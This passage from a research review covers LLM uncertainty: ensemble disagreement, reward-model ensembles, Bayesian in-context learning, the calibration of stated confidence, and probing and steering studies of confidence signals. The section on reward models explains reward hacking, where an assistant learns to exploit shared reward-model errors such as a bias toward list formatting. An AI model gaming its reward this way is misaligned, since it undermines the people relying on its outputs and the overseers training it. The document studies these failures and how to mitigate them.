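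As the groups grow, the variance between their average predictions goes to zero, even though the predictions within each group vary as much as before. If individual predictions have a variance of 0.04, the averages of groups of 16 have a variance of 0.0025. Someone who saw only the group averages would conclude there was almost no uncertainty.

Kirsch showed this effect with 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. As he combined them into larger groups, the disagreement between groups about pictures of house numbers collapsed, and it gradually became less useful for detecting that the pictures came from another dataset. He suggests that a wide network may behave like such a group because its layers average over many units. Consistent with this, wider networks trained on handwritten digits disagreed less, while their accuracy stayed about the same. He recovered some of the hidden disagreement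 by splitting large vision models into sub-models.

Kirsch presents this implicit averaging as a hypothesis and did not test it on language models. Disagreement remained useful even as it declined. In the experiment with digits, wider networks were slightly better at recognising images of clothing as unfamiliar, although the absolute difference in their uncertainty between the two kinds of image had shrunk. Disagreement can still rank inputs by how unfamiliar they are when its overall level falls, but a fixed threshold for flagging unfamiliar inputs would no longer work.

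The spread in the Delphi family of language models fell by about half between 447 million and 9.7 billion parameters, so "collapse" is also too strong a word for these results. The error left after pooling fell further. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Rosso, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) found power-law trends in vision models and a weak dependence on data in fine-tuned language models. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues interpret those trends as laws for only the part of uncertainty that is visible as disagreement between models. On this reading, a fall in measured uncertainty shows that the models have become more alike, but does not by itself show how much their error has fallen.

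### Reward models with the same blind spots

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model predicts how much people would like a reply, and the assistant learns to write replies that score well. Where the reward model is wrong, the assistant can learn to exploit the error, which is called reward hacking. An ensemble of reward models might help if its members don't share the error and so disagree about the exploited replies. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used either the lowest score in the ensemble or the average score minus a penalty for disagreement. Both methods reduced reward hacking.

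Neither rule helps if the members make the same mistake. Suppose reply A deserves a score of 5 and reply B a score of 6, but every reward model adds 3 points to A because it is formatted as a list. All the models then give A about 8 and B about 6. The average, the lowest score and the penalised average all favour A, and the close agreement between the models wrongly suggests that their scores are reliable.

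Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, fine-tuned an ensemble of reward models from one pretrained language model, giving each member different starting values for the final layer and a different resample of the preference data. The ensemble's averaged predictions were well calibrated, but disagreement between members was only weakly related to the ensemble's errors. Choosing new training comparisons by disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they shared their pretraining, and suggested pretraining several models.

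Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that reward models with different pretraining seeds formed better ensembles than those that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, and that both kinds of ensemble did better than a single reward model. Neither kind eliminated reward hacking, because all the members shared some errors. Different seeds give the members different starting points, but they all learn from the same preference data.

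Later methods try to increase diversity among ensemble members that share a pretrained network. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai and colleagues (2023) trained reward adapters with the same kind of diversity term that Riaz and colleagues later used for mathematical search. Such a term can keep adapters from becoming copies of one another, but it will not necessarily correct a mistake in the frozen network or the preference data, because adapters that differ in other respects may still share that mistake.

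### Is in-context learning Bayesian?

A single network might still carry out a kind of Bayesian inference through in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to the parameters. Pretraining gives a reason to expect this. If the training text were made up of many sequences of coin flips, each from a coin with a different bias, the predictor with the lowest average log loss would treat the distribution of biases as a prior and update it after every flip. The resulting posterior would describe uncertainty about the coin's bias and not about the network's parameters, which stay fixed, so it would not replace an ensemble.

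Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a condition that any such predictor must meet. Let $p_n$ be the predicted probability of heads after $n$ flips. If the order of the flips carries no information, a Bayesian predictor satisfies the martingale property,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[p_{n+1} \mid \text{first } n \text{ flips}\big] = p_n ,$$

where the next flip comes from the model's own prediction. A predictor cannot expect its view to move in a particular direction, because it would then already have a reason to change it.

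For example, if all biases of a coin are equally likely at first and two of three flips land heads, the Bayesian probability of heads on the next flip is 60%. It becomes 66.7% after another head and 50% after a tail, so its expected value is still $0.6 \times 0.667 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.6$. A model that started at 60% but moved to 80% after a head and 50% after a tail would have an expected next prediction of 68%. Continuing the sequence with its own samples would, on average, make it more confident of heads, although those samples contain no new evidence about the coin.

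The martingale property is necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian learning, since a model that always predicts 50% satisfies it without learning anything. Falck and colleagues therefore also tested whether uncertainty fell with more examples, as it should in a Bayesian learner. Their experiments used coin flips, normally distributed numbers and an artificial language task. They found that the models did not always satisfy the martingale property and that uncertainty did not always fall as expected. They concluded that in-context learning in the models they tested was not Bayesian.

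Chlon and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Are Bayesian, in Expectation, Not in Realization*, trace the violations to positional encodings, which mark each token's position in a transformer's input. These encodings make predictions depend on the order of the examples even when the order should not matter. Chlon and colleagues argue that the predictions are close to Bayesian when averaged over orderings. The two results are compatible, since a model can be nearly Bayesian on average and still give different probabilities for different orderings of the same examples. A user who sees one reply to one prompt gets the probability for that ordering only.

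## How reliable stated probabilities are

A stated probability is the easiest of the four sources to obtain. It refers to the claim itself, so it isn't split among different wordings of the same answer. But a model trained on text learns to write the numbers people write, and these may not match how often the model is right.

### Ways of asking

Researchers ask for confidence in four main ways.

| What the model gives | Sample prompt |
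|---|---|
| A number after the answer | "Answer the question, then state the probability (0.0 to 1.0) that you are right." |
| Several guesses with probabilities | "List your four most likely answers and a probability for each." |
| Reasoning before the number | "Work through the problem in steps. Then give your answer and a percentage for your confidence." |
| A word | "Answer the question and rate your answer as almost certain, likely, about even, unlikely or almost no chance." |

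Researchers can also ask for the number in a second message, after the model has answered. In a variant called self-probing, they show the answer to the model in a new conversation and ask how likely it is to be correct. This resembles P(True), except that the model writes its confidence as a number, whereas P(True) uses the probability of a token. In another variant, researchers ask for a confidence in each step of a solution and multiply them, so five steps at 95% each give 77%. On multiple-choice questions, they may ask for a probability for every option. If the probabilities do not add up to 1, as sometimes happens, researchers divide each by the total, so 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.67, 0.25 and 0.08.

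### Early results, from 2023

Researchers had a practical reason to ask the first assistants for stated probabilities, because reinforcement learning from human feedback seemed to have worsened the calibration of their token probabilities. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested five such models on 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. They compared the stated probabilities with what they called the model's conditional probability. Most of the models did not reveal token probabilities, so the researchers estimated this by sampled agreement, the share of ten samples that gave the most common answer.

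Each table cell gives three ECE values: one from ten samples, one from a probability stated with one guess, and one from a probability stated with four guesses.

| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140, 0.068, 0.054 | 0.256, 0.234, 0.065 | 0.451, 0.389, 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078, 0.024, 0.041 | 0.219, 0.201, 0.056 | 0.445, 0.350, 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074, 0.049, 0.075 | 0.216, 0.265, 0.151 | 0.432, 0.440, 0.372 |
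| Claude 2 | 0.089, 0.072, 0.072 | 0.181, 0.204, 0.048 | 0.409, 0.345, 0.274 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151, 0.071, 0.069 | 0.266, 0.196, 0.105 | 0.405, 0.386, 0.231 |

Stated probabilities had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than sampling in 12 of the 15 cases when the model gave one guess, and in 14 when it gave four. The paper's definition of ECE mentions a squared error, so its ECE figures are best compared only with one another.

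Asking for four guesses probably helps because the model has to divide the probability among them, which leaves less for the first. Tian and colleagues took the idea from psychology, where people become less overconfident if they first consider how they might be wrong. But lower stated probabilities don't necessarily distinguish right answers from wrong ones any better. On SciQ, four guesses cut GPT-4's calibration error from 0.201 to 0.056, while a measure of how well its confidence picked out the right answers fell slightly, from 0.843 to 0.815. Temperature scaling alone would have cut the one-guess error to 0.084.

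How the probability was requested also mattered. GPT-3.5's calibration error on TriviaQA was 0.068 when it gave its answer and probability together, and 0.131 when it was asked for the probability in a second message. Step-by-step reasoning made no noticeable difference, though most of these questions test recall rather than reasoning.

A second study from the same year came to a gloomier conclusion. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, asked five models for an answer and a confidence on eight datasets, which covered arithmetic, dates, counting objects, common sense, sports, law and business ethics. The averages were:

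| Model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.520 | 0.513 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.461 | 0.525 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.436 | 0.564 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.377 | 0.551 |
| GPT-4 | 0.180 | 0.627 |

Most of the stated values were multiples of 5 between 80% and 100%, a pattern that Xiong and colleagues suspect imitates how people talk about confidence. Of the prompts they tried, self-probing improved GPT-4 most consistently and asking for several guesses worked best for GPT-3.5, but no prompt was best in every case.

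On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, a better prompt made GPT-4's stated confidence less useful. With the plain prompt, its ECE was 0.31 and its AUROC was 0.81. With step-by-step reasoning, it answered 93.6% of the problems correctly and stated 100% confidence in every answer. Its ECE improved to 0.064, but its AUROC fell to 0.5, which is chance level, because identical confidence scores can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

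The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Tian and colleagues asked whether a stated number was better than sampled agreement, but the better method can still have a large error. For example, GPT-4's error with one guess was 0.35 on TruthfulQA. On reasoning tasks, Xiong and colleagues found that agreement among five samples did better than a single stated number. For GPT-3.5, using agreement raised the average AUROC from 0.564 to 0.730 and lowered ECE from 0.250 to 0.187. Whether stated numbers or sampled agreement works better therefore seems to depend on the questions.

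### Hard questions and easy questions

Newer models are still overconfident on average, but their calibration depends strongly on how difficult the questions are. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, a study with a preregistered analysis plan, tested 11 models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI on six sets of questions. Their average stated confidence was 88%, and they were right 79% of the time.

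On logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, Llama 3.1 70B stated 89.5% confidence but got 38.4% right. On reading questions from the SAT, a college admission test, OpenAI's o3 stated 75.6% confidence and got 97.7% right. Such comparisons mix differences in difficulty with differences in subject matter, so the researchers built the LifeEval question set to vary difficulty alone.

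A LifeEval question gives a person's sex and an age that the person has already reached, for example an American man who has lived to at least 25. The model guesses his age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. No real person is involved. The true probability comes from official US life tables:

$$\Pr\big(|Y-\hat y| \le r\big) = \sum_{i=\hat y-r}^{\hat y+r} S_i\, q_i ,$$

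where $\hat y$ is the guess, $r$ the radius, $S_i$ the probability that such a person survives to age $i$, and $q_i$ the probability of dying at age $i$ after reaching it. Researchers can therefore check every stated probability against a known one, which most tests do not allow.

At a radius of one year, the models stated an average probability of 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. When the radius increased to 20 years, the true probability rose by 82 percentage points, while the average stated probability rose by only 46.

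The researchers summarised this with the slope from a regression of overconfidence on difficulty. The slope would be 0 for a model whose confidence followed difficulty perfectly and about 1 for a model whose stated confidence never changed. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so its confidence, which averaged 79.8%, hardly changed with the radius. The slope was 0.604 for GPT-4o and 0.053 for DeepSeek-R1.

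People are also overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. It can arise when confidence varies too little with the true chance of being right, even without any bias towards optimism. Suppose a model's confidence always lies halfway between its true chance of being right and 70%. It is underconfident on questions where its chance is 96%, because it states 83%, and overconfident where its chance is 40%, because it states 55%.

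### Whether reasoning models do better

Five of the 11 models were reasoning models and the other six were chat models. The table gives the average ECE of each group, based on the paper's figures.

| Question set | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| LifeEval | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Law school logic puzzles | 0.186 | 0.395 |
| Judging supplied answers (HaluEval) | 0.154 | 0.202 |
| True-or-false trivia (BoolQ) | 0.100 | 0.123 |
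| SAT reading | 0.140 | 0.155 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.064 | 0.067 |

The reasoning models had lower error on every set, but the difference on science questions was negligible. On the logic puzzles, much of the difference came from accuracy, since the reasoning models were right on about 75% and the chat models on 45%. LifeEval is more informative because the two groups guessed almost equally well, with average scores of 54.2% and 52.8%. The correlation between stated and true probability there was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models.

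Recall of the public life tables may explain part of this result. A language model acting as a judge found clear use of specific table values in half of o3's answers and in more than 70% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in almost none from the two Claude reasoning models. On answers without any sign of the tables, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an error of 0.037 and Claude Sonnet 4 had an error of 0.071, compared with an average of 0.133 for the chat models. Recall is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although GPT-4o, a chat model, came close to Sonnet 4 with an error of 0.084.

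Reasoning models can also be badly miscalibrated. In HaluEval, the prompt presented an answer as the model's own earlier work and asked how likely it was to be correct. About half of the answers were false. Claude Sonnet 4 stated an average probability of 95.7%, which gave it an error of 0.45, the highest of the 11 models.

The reasoning and chat models differ in size, age and training as well as in reasoning, and the distinction between the two groups is not sharp. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the study counts as a chat model, solved 96.5% of the logic puzzles, as many as the best reasoning models. Varying only the amount of reasoning within one model is a better test. GPT-5 had a better Brier score at its standard reasoning setting than at its low one, which also suggests that reasoning helps, but higher accuracy alone can improve a Brier score. On present evidence, reasoning models state confidence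 better on some tasks, but it is uncertain how much the reasoning itself contributes.

### Too few values

Stated probabilities also tend to repeat the same few numbers. In the LifeEval answers, 91.4% of the chat models' confidences were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% for the reasoning models. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found a more extreme case. They asked Qwen3-32B to label film review sentences from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative and to state its confidence. It used eight values across the dataset, from 60% to 98%, and gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved similarly, and both models showed the pattern with reasoning on or off.

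This matters to anyone who uses confidence to decide which answers a person should check. Rejecting the 23.6% of Qwen's labels with the lowest confidence left the rest 97.9% accurate. The next possible threshold rejected 39.7% and left the rest 98.7% accurate. Someone who needed 98% accuracy would have to reject another 16% of the labels, because no threshold lay between the two.

Having only a few distinct confidence values can also distort comparisons between methods. One common measure is the area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC). The curve plots the accuracy of the remaining answers against the share rejected. A method with few distinct values produces only a few points on the curve, so researchers have to decide how to fill the gaps. Many join the points with straight lines, which wrongly assumes that there are thresholds between them.

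The error is easiest to see for a model that is right 70% of the time and always states 95%. Its accuracy is 0.7 when no answers are rejected and, by convention, 1 when all are. A straight line between these two points gives an area of 0.85. A stepwise curve, which stays at the last accuracy that a real threshold achieved, gives 0.70. Random confidence values would also give about 0.70, so using a straight line inflates the score of a model that always states the same number. AUROC as defined earlier avoids this problem because it counts a tie as half.

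Merdjanovska and colleagues computed the area both ways for Qwen3-32B, averaged over four classification datasets:

| Source of confidence | Straight lines | Steps | Share of answers with the five most common values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four samples | 0.808 | 0.683 | 100% |
| Stated number, one guess | 0.758 | 0.713 | 92% |
| Stated numbers, two guesses | 0.757 | 0.731 | 93% |
| Average of stated numbers from four samples | 0.741 | 0.734 | 45% |
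| Token probability of the label | 0.723 | 0.723 | 0% |

Sampled agreement drops from first place to last. Four samples allow only a handful of values, so its lead came from the straight lines.

The researchers' remedy uses the token probabilities of the digits. When a model writes "95", it has also given some probability to other digits in both positions, and plain stated confidence discards this information. If $x_1$ is the tens digit and $x_2$ the units digit, the weighted confidence in per cent is

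$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d \; P(x_1 = d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d \; P(x_2 = d).$$

Suppose the model gives the tens digit a 70% probability of being 9 and a 30% probability of being 8, and gives the units digit an 80% probability of being 5 and a 20% probability of being 0. Weighting each digit by its probability gives an average of 8.7 for the tens digit and 4 for the units digit, so the confidence is 87 + 4 = 91%, rather than the 95% given by the most likely digits. The choice of units digit depends on the tens digit, but this calculation treats them as independent because standard interfaces return probabilities only for the sequence the model wrote.

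On SST-2, weighting the digits increased the number of distinct values from eight to 630. A threshold that rejected 28.1% of the labels was then enough to reach 98% accuracy. Across the four datasets, the area with steps rose from 0.713 to 0.736, about the same as for averaging four stated numbers, with a quarter of the computation. The other measures changed little, with AUROC rising from 0.661 to 0.670 and ECE falling from 0.235 to 0.234. Digit weighting gives users finer thresholds, but it barely reduces overconfidence and requires access to token probabilities.

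### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from dozens of subjects, with short or multiple-choice answers. Scale Labs publishes a leaderboard for it and uses each model's stated confidence to compute the root mean square calibration error, the variant that gives large gaps more weight. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces Scale AI's results as of February 2026. The last column, added for comparison, shows the approximate error of a model with the same accuracy that always stated 100% confidence.

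| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46% | 66% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% | 68% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% | 76% |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3% | 79% | 92% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83% | 94% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 4.5% | 77% | 95% |
| Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80% | 96% |

All of these models were severely overconfident. Gemini 3.1 Pro was by far the most accurate, yet its error was only 4 points below that of a model that always stated 100% confidence. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Pro were much less accurate but had slightly lower errors, which means they stated lower confidence.

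Accuracy on the exam has risen since. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5 at 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 at 54.9%. A model with 55.5% accuracy that always claimed 100% confidence would have a calibration error of about 45%, lower than any in the table. A falling calibration error on this exam is therefore weak evidence that models have become better at judging their answers.

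The exam probably makes models look more overconfident than they are in everyday use, because overconfidence is greatest on hard questions. Faulty answer keys add to the effect, since a confident right answer is then counted as a confident mistake. A 2025 investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the keys for text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the exam's organisers partly replicated this finding.

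High accuracy does not guarantee useful confidence on other tests either. On ConfidenceBench's four-option questions, guessing at random and always stating 25% gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875. ffrench-Constant and colleagues report that several reasonably accurate models did worse than this, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the score of 0.213 given earlier.

### What "likely" means as a number

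Assistants express doubt in words more often than in numbers, and a word is only useful if the reader's interpretation roughly matches how the model uses it. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) gave 19 models 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", and asked for a number between 0 and 100 to match each one. They compared the answers with average human answers that Mosteller and Youtz had compiled from 20 earlier studies.

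The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, and their numbers were close to people's for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For most other expressions, the models gave higher numbers than people did. The largest difference was for "possible", at about 51 for the models and 37 for people. People also differ among themselves on this word, since some take it to mean a chance near zero and others a chance near 50%. The numbers for "unlikely" and "likely" add up to about 96 for the models and 85 for people.

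A patient who reads that side effects are "unlikely" may therefore imagine a smaller risk than the model would give if asked for a number. This inference is limited because the researchers asked about the words in isolation. They cite an earlier finding by Belem and colleagues that models assign a higher number to the same expression when it accompanies a statement the models treat as true.

Petridis and colleagues also checked whether each model was consistent with itself. They gave it a random number from 0 to 100, asked for a word that described that probability, and then asked in a separate query what number the word stood for. A model that always answered 50 would be off by 25 points on average. Some error is unavoidable, because a model that uses only $k$ different numbers can at best place them in the middle of $k$ intervals of width $100/k$, and a random number is on average $25/k$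 from the middle of its interval.

GPT-5.5 used only 15 different numbers, so its error could not fall much below 1.7 points. Its actual error was 4.5 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 6.0. GPT-5.4 nano and three small open models, Qwen 14B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, had errors of 26 to 28 points, worse than always answering 50. When asked to explain its answers, GPT-5.4 nano sometimes reversed the scale, although the prompt defined 0 and 100.

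Developers can assign a probability to a word such as "likely" by measuring how often a model's answers are right when it uses that word, instead of relying on the word's usual meaning. Tian and colleagues tested both methods with GPT-4. On SciQ, ECE was 0.148 when they converted the model's words to numbers using a survey of 123 people, and 0.028 when they used each word's accuracy on held-out questions. On TruthfulQA, the same change lowered ECE from 0.241 to 0.082. Using measured accuracy is a form of recalibration, so it requires questions with known answers, and a value for "likely" fitted to science questions may be wrong for legal ones.

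## What a stated probability reflects inside the model

A model may state a wrong probability because it has no good estimate of its own accuracy, or because it has one but states a number that depends on something else. In the second case, calibration could improve without the model learning anything new about the questions.

### Weak agreement with internal signals

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the confidence that 30 models expressed in language with internal confidence signals on ten tasks. The two agreed only weakly on individual questions. Agreement tended to be higher on easier tasks and for stronger base models. Prompts that suggested an attitude raised the stated confidence without bringing it closer to the internal signals.

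*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) is a preregistered study of five models on six tiers of tasks. It found that stated confidence had a pooled correlation of only 0.086 with internal and behavioural signals, although those signals agreed moderately with each other in most cases.

Internal signals can also identify errors better than stated confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested Gemma 3 4B, a small model, on 1,000 trivia questions. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, barely above chance. The entropy of the first token's probabilities reached 0.701, and a classifier trained on the network's internal activity reached up to 0.837.

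A stated probability can come from a model's internal estimate even if the two correlate weakly. If a model stated 95% whenever its internal estimate was above 60%, the estimate would fully determine the stated probability, yet the two would hardly correlate. The 30-model study found that differences in how the confidence values were distributed explained much of its result. To find out what the stated probability depends on, researchers have to test what else it predicts, or change something inside the model and see whether it changes.

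### Confidence and the decision to commit

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested whether a model's stated confidence predicts what the model will do with its answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. The model first answered a question, then rated in a separate prompt how likely the answer was to be correct. In a third prompt, it either committed to the answer, which would then go to a fictitious user, or abstained. The first two prompts did not mention this choice.

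Four models answered without reasoning: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B. They took 2,000 factual questions from SimpleQA, converted to multiple choice, and 500 from MMLU-Pro. Kumaran compared their stated confidence with the token probability of the chosen option after temperature scaling. For each signal, he calculated

$$\text{gap} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}},$$

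which is positive if the signal predicts the decision better than it predicts correctness. The table covers the eight combinations of model and dataset, with confidence stated on a ten-step verbal scale.

| Measure | Stated confidence | Token probability |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for correctness, range | 0.53 to 0.65 | 0.62 to 0.80 |
| Gap, median | +0.13 | +0.02 |
| AUROC for abstention after removing what the two signals share, median | 0.64 | 0.63 |
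| AUROC for correctness after removing what the two signals share, median | 0.49 | 0.69 |

Stated confidence predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness, while token probabilities predicted both about equally well. The result persisted when Kumaran removed the third prompt's warning that some questions had no correct option. Four reasoning models (Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B in its thinking mode) showed the same pattern on four datasets. The gap was positive in 15 of 16 combinations, with a median of +0.16.

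A positive gap alone proves little, because a genuine estimate of correctness could produce one. In the earlier example, the model is perfectly calibrated, with 80% confidence on half of the questions and 60% on the other half, and its AUROC for correctness is 0.62. If it commits whenever its confidence exceeds 70%, its confidence perfectly predicts whether it commits. The AUROC for the decision is then 1, so the gap is 0.38.

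Kumaran used regression to remove the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted whether the model would abstain, but it was close to chance at predicting whether an answer was correct. He concludes that stated confidence contains a separate component, a readiness to commit. If stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, he argues, the remainder would have predicted neither outcome.

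That last step holds only if the noise affects the number but not the decision. Suppose two answers each have a 60% chance of being right, but the model mistakenly estimates 75% for one and 65% for the other. With a threshold of 70%, it commits to the first answer and abstains on the second. Subtracting the true 60% leaves errors of 15 and 5 points, which predict the decision but not correctness. A model that acts on a flawed estimate of correctness could therefore give much the same result as one with a separate readiness to commit. In several combinations, the remainder was higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Random errors would not explain this pattern, but the average AUROC of 0.47 was close to chance.

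Kumaran accepts that a poor estimate of correctness can still count as confidence. On either account, a high number is better evidence that the model will keep its answer than that the answer is right.

### How probes and steering work

Experiments on open models can look further, because researchers can read and change their activations. As a transformer processes text, it keeps a list of several thousand numbers, a vector $h$, for every token, and each layer updates it. A linear probe is a weighted sum of those numbers,

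$$\hat y = w \cdot h + b,$$

with weights $w$ and a constant $b$ fitted so that $\hat y$ predicts something of interest, such as whether the answer is right. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations. It doesn't show that the model uses it.

Activation steering tests for use. Researchers often average the activations from cases with high confidence, subtract the average from cases with low confidence, and add a multiple of the difference $v$ while the model runs:

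$$h' = h + \alpha v .$$

If the stated number rises with positive $\alpha$ and falls with negative $\alpha$, changes along $v$ affect the number. The cosine between two directions measures how closely they align. It is 1 if they are the same, −1 if they are opposite and 0 if they are orthogonal (at right angles). Adding $v$ does not change the output of a probe whose direction is orthogonal to $v$.

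### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) applied both methods to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. They measured each model's accuracy on each question over 50 attempts and trained a probe to predict it from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. In Qwen2.5, the probe's output correlated with accuracy at 0.80. They trained another probe to predict the confidence the model stated when asked to rate its chance of success without solving the problem.

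The cosine between the two probes' directions was below 0.04 in every layer. This is weaker evidence of separation than it sounds, because two random directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. Orthogonal directions can also carry the same information. If two coordinates of $h$ always rise and fall together, two probes that each read a different one are orthogonal but give identical outputs.

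A further test largely answers this objection. Miao and Ungar found the ten directions that best predicted accuracy and removed them from the activations. A new probe for stated confidence still had 96% to 99% of the original probe's explanatory power. When they instead removed the ten directions that best predicted stated confidence, the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96% of its explanatory power. As far as linear probes can detect, most of the information that predicts accuracy is therefore separate from the information that predicts stated confidence.

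To build a steering vector, the researchers asked for confidence ratings under 11 instructions, most of which urged caution or confidence. They compared high and low ratings of the same question, so the vector could not come from differences between questions. On the MATH dataset, Mistral's average stated confidence was 65% without steering. It fell to 23% at $\alpha = -0.75$ and rose to 99% at $\alpha = 0.75$. A vector built from mathematics problems also worked on trivia. These results show that the vector affects the stated number. Since it came partly from instructions to sound more or less sure, it may represent a way of reporting confidence rather than a belief about accuracy.

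Miao and Ungar then combined the two methods. For each question, they used the accuracy probe's estimate as the target and chose the steering strength that would bring the stated confidence to it. ECE on MATH fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen.

The researchers conclude that the models have the knowledge needed for good calibration but fail to express it. The intervention supports this less directly than the figures suggest, because all the information about accuracy came from a probe trained on graded answers. Steering made the model state the probe's estimate, which the researchers could have reported themselves. The probe might also rely on general signs of question difficulty that have little to do with the particular model. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics* found that, on recall questions, a baseline using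 only the prompt explained much of the signal that probes detected early in the network.

Miao and Ungar calculated directions for confidence and accuracy from differences in average activations. The cosine between them was as high as +0.26 when the prompt asked only for a confidence rating, but as low as −0.63 when it asked for a rating and a solution together. They attribute the change to reasoning that contaminates the confidence signal. But the joint prompt asked for the rating first, and they took activations from the end of the prompt, so reasoning the model had already written can't be the cause. The change may instead come from the model preparing to solve the problem.

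### Confidence computed during the answer

Miao and Ungar mostly studied confidence ratings made before the model answered. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied ratings of finished answers. They asked whether a model computes its confidence when prompted for a number, or computes it while answering and retrieves it later.

Their main experiments used Gemma 3 27B on trivia. The important position was the line break immediately after the answer. A transformer processes each token using only the tokens before it, so the activations at the line break cannot depend on a later request for confidence. The researchers intervened there in several ways:

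| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Steer at the line break | Stated confidence rose or fell, with the largest effect in layers 21 to 25 |
| Steer at the token after the line break | No effect |
| Corrupt the answer's tokens, then restore the original activations at the line break | Confidence collapsed, then partly recovered |
| Insert the line-break activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one | Confidence fell |
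| Stop the last token of the prompt from reading the line break | Up to about 21% of the stated numbers changed |
| Stop that token from reading the question and answer | About 10% changed, no more than in a control |

Steering also worked at the last token, just before the model writes its confidence, but in later layers (30 to 35). Together, the results indicate that the model gathers information about its answer at the line break and retrieves it when asked for a number. The swap is especially informative because it moved the confidence towards that of the other question without changing the question or answer.

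Information about confidence can also bypass the line break. Restoring the activations there brought back only part of the confidence, and the blocking result in the table appeared only with a short prompt. With a longer prompt, blocking the same connection had no effect, perhaps because the information passed through the tokens in between.

These interventions show where the number comes from but not what it measures, because a stored decision to stand by an answer could be swapped in the same way as a stored estimate of correctness. Kumaran later trained probes at the equivalent position in Gemma 4 31B, before the model had seen the choice between committing and abstaining. The probes predicted that choice with an AUROC of 0.94 but correctness with only 0.66, and the directions for the two were nearly orthogonal (cosine −0.01). At the end of the question, before the options and the answer,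 the AUROCs were 0.68 and 0.53. Most of the information about the decision therefore appeared after the model had answered.

He also steered Gemma 4, the only model he tested this way, along the part of the stated-confidence direction that was orthogonal to the token-probability direction. Steering towards low confidence made the model abstain more often, so activity linked to stated confidence can influence whether it abstains. The test doesn't show whether that activity represents readiness to commit or a mistaken estimate of correctness.

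### Circuits that raise confidence in wrong answers

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B that produce high confidence in wrong answers. After a model answered incorrectly, they replaced the wrong answer in the conversation with the correct one and measured how much the model's tendency to give high numbers rather than low ones changed. They then traced the cases in which the replacement sharply reduced confidence.

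Cutting a small set of connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, removed 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers. The important components were mainly in the middle and later layers and were largely the same across question sets. Steering ten of them reduced ECE on PopQA, a set of factual questions, from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama.

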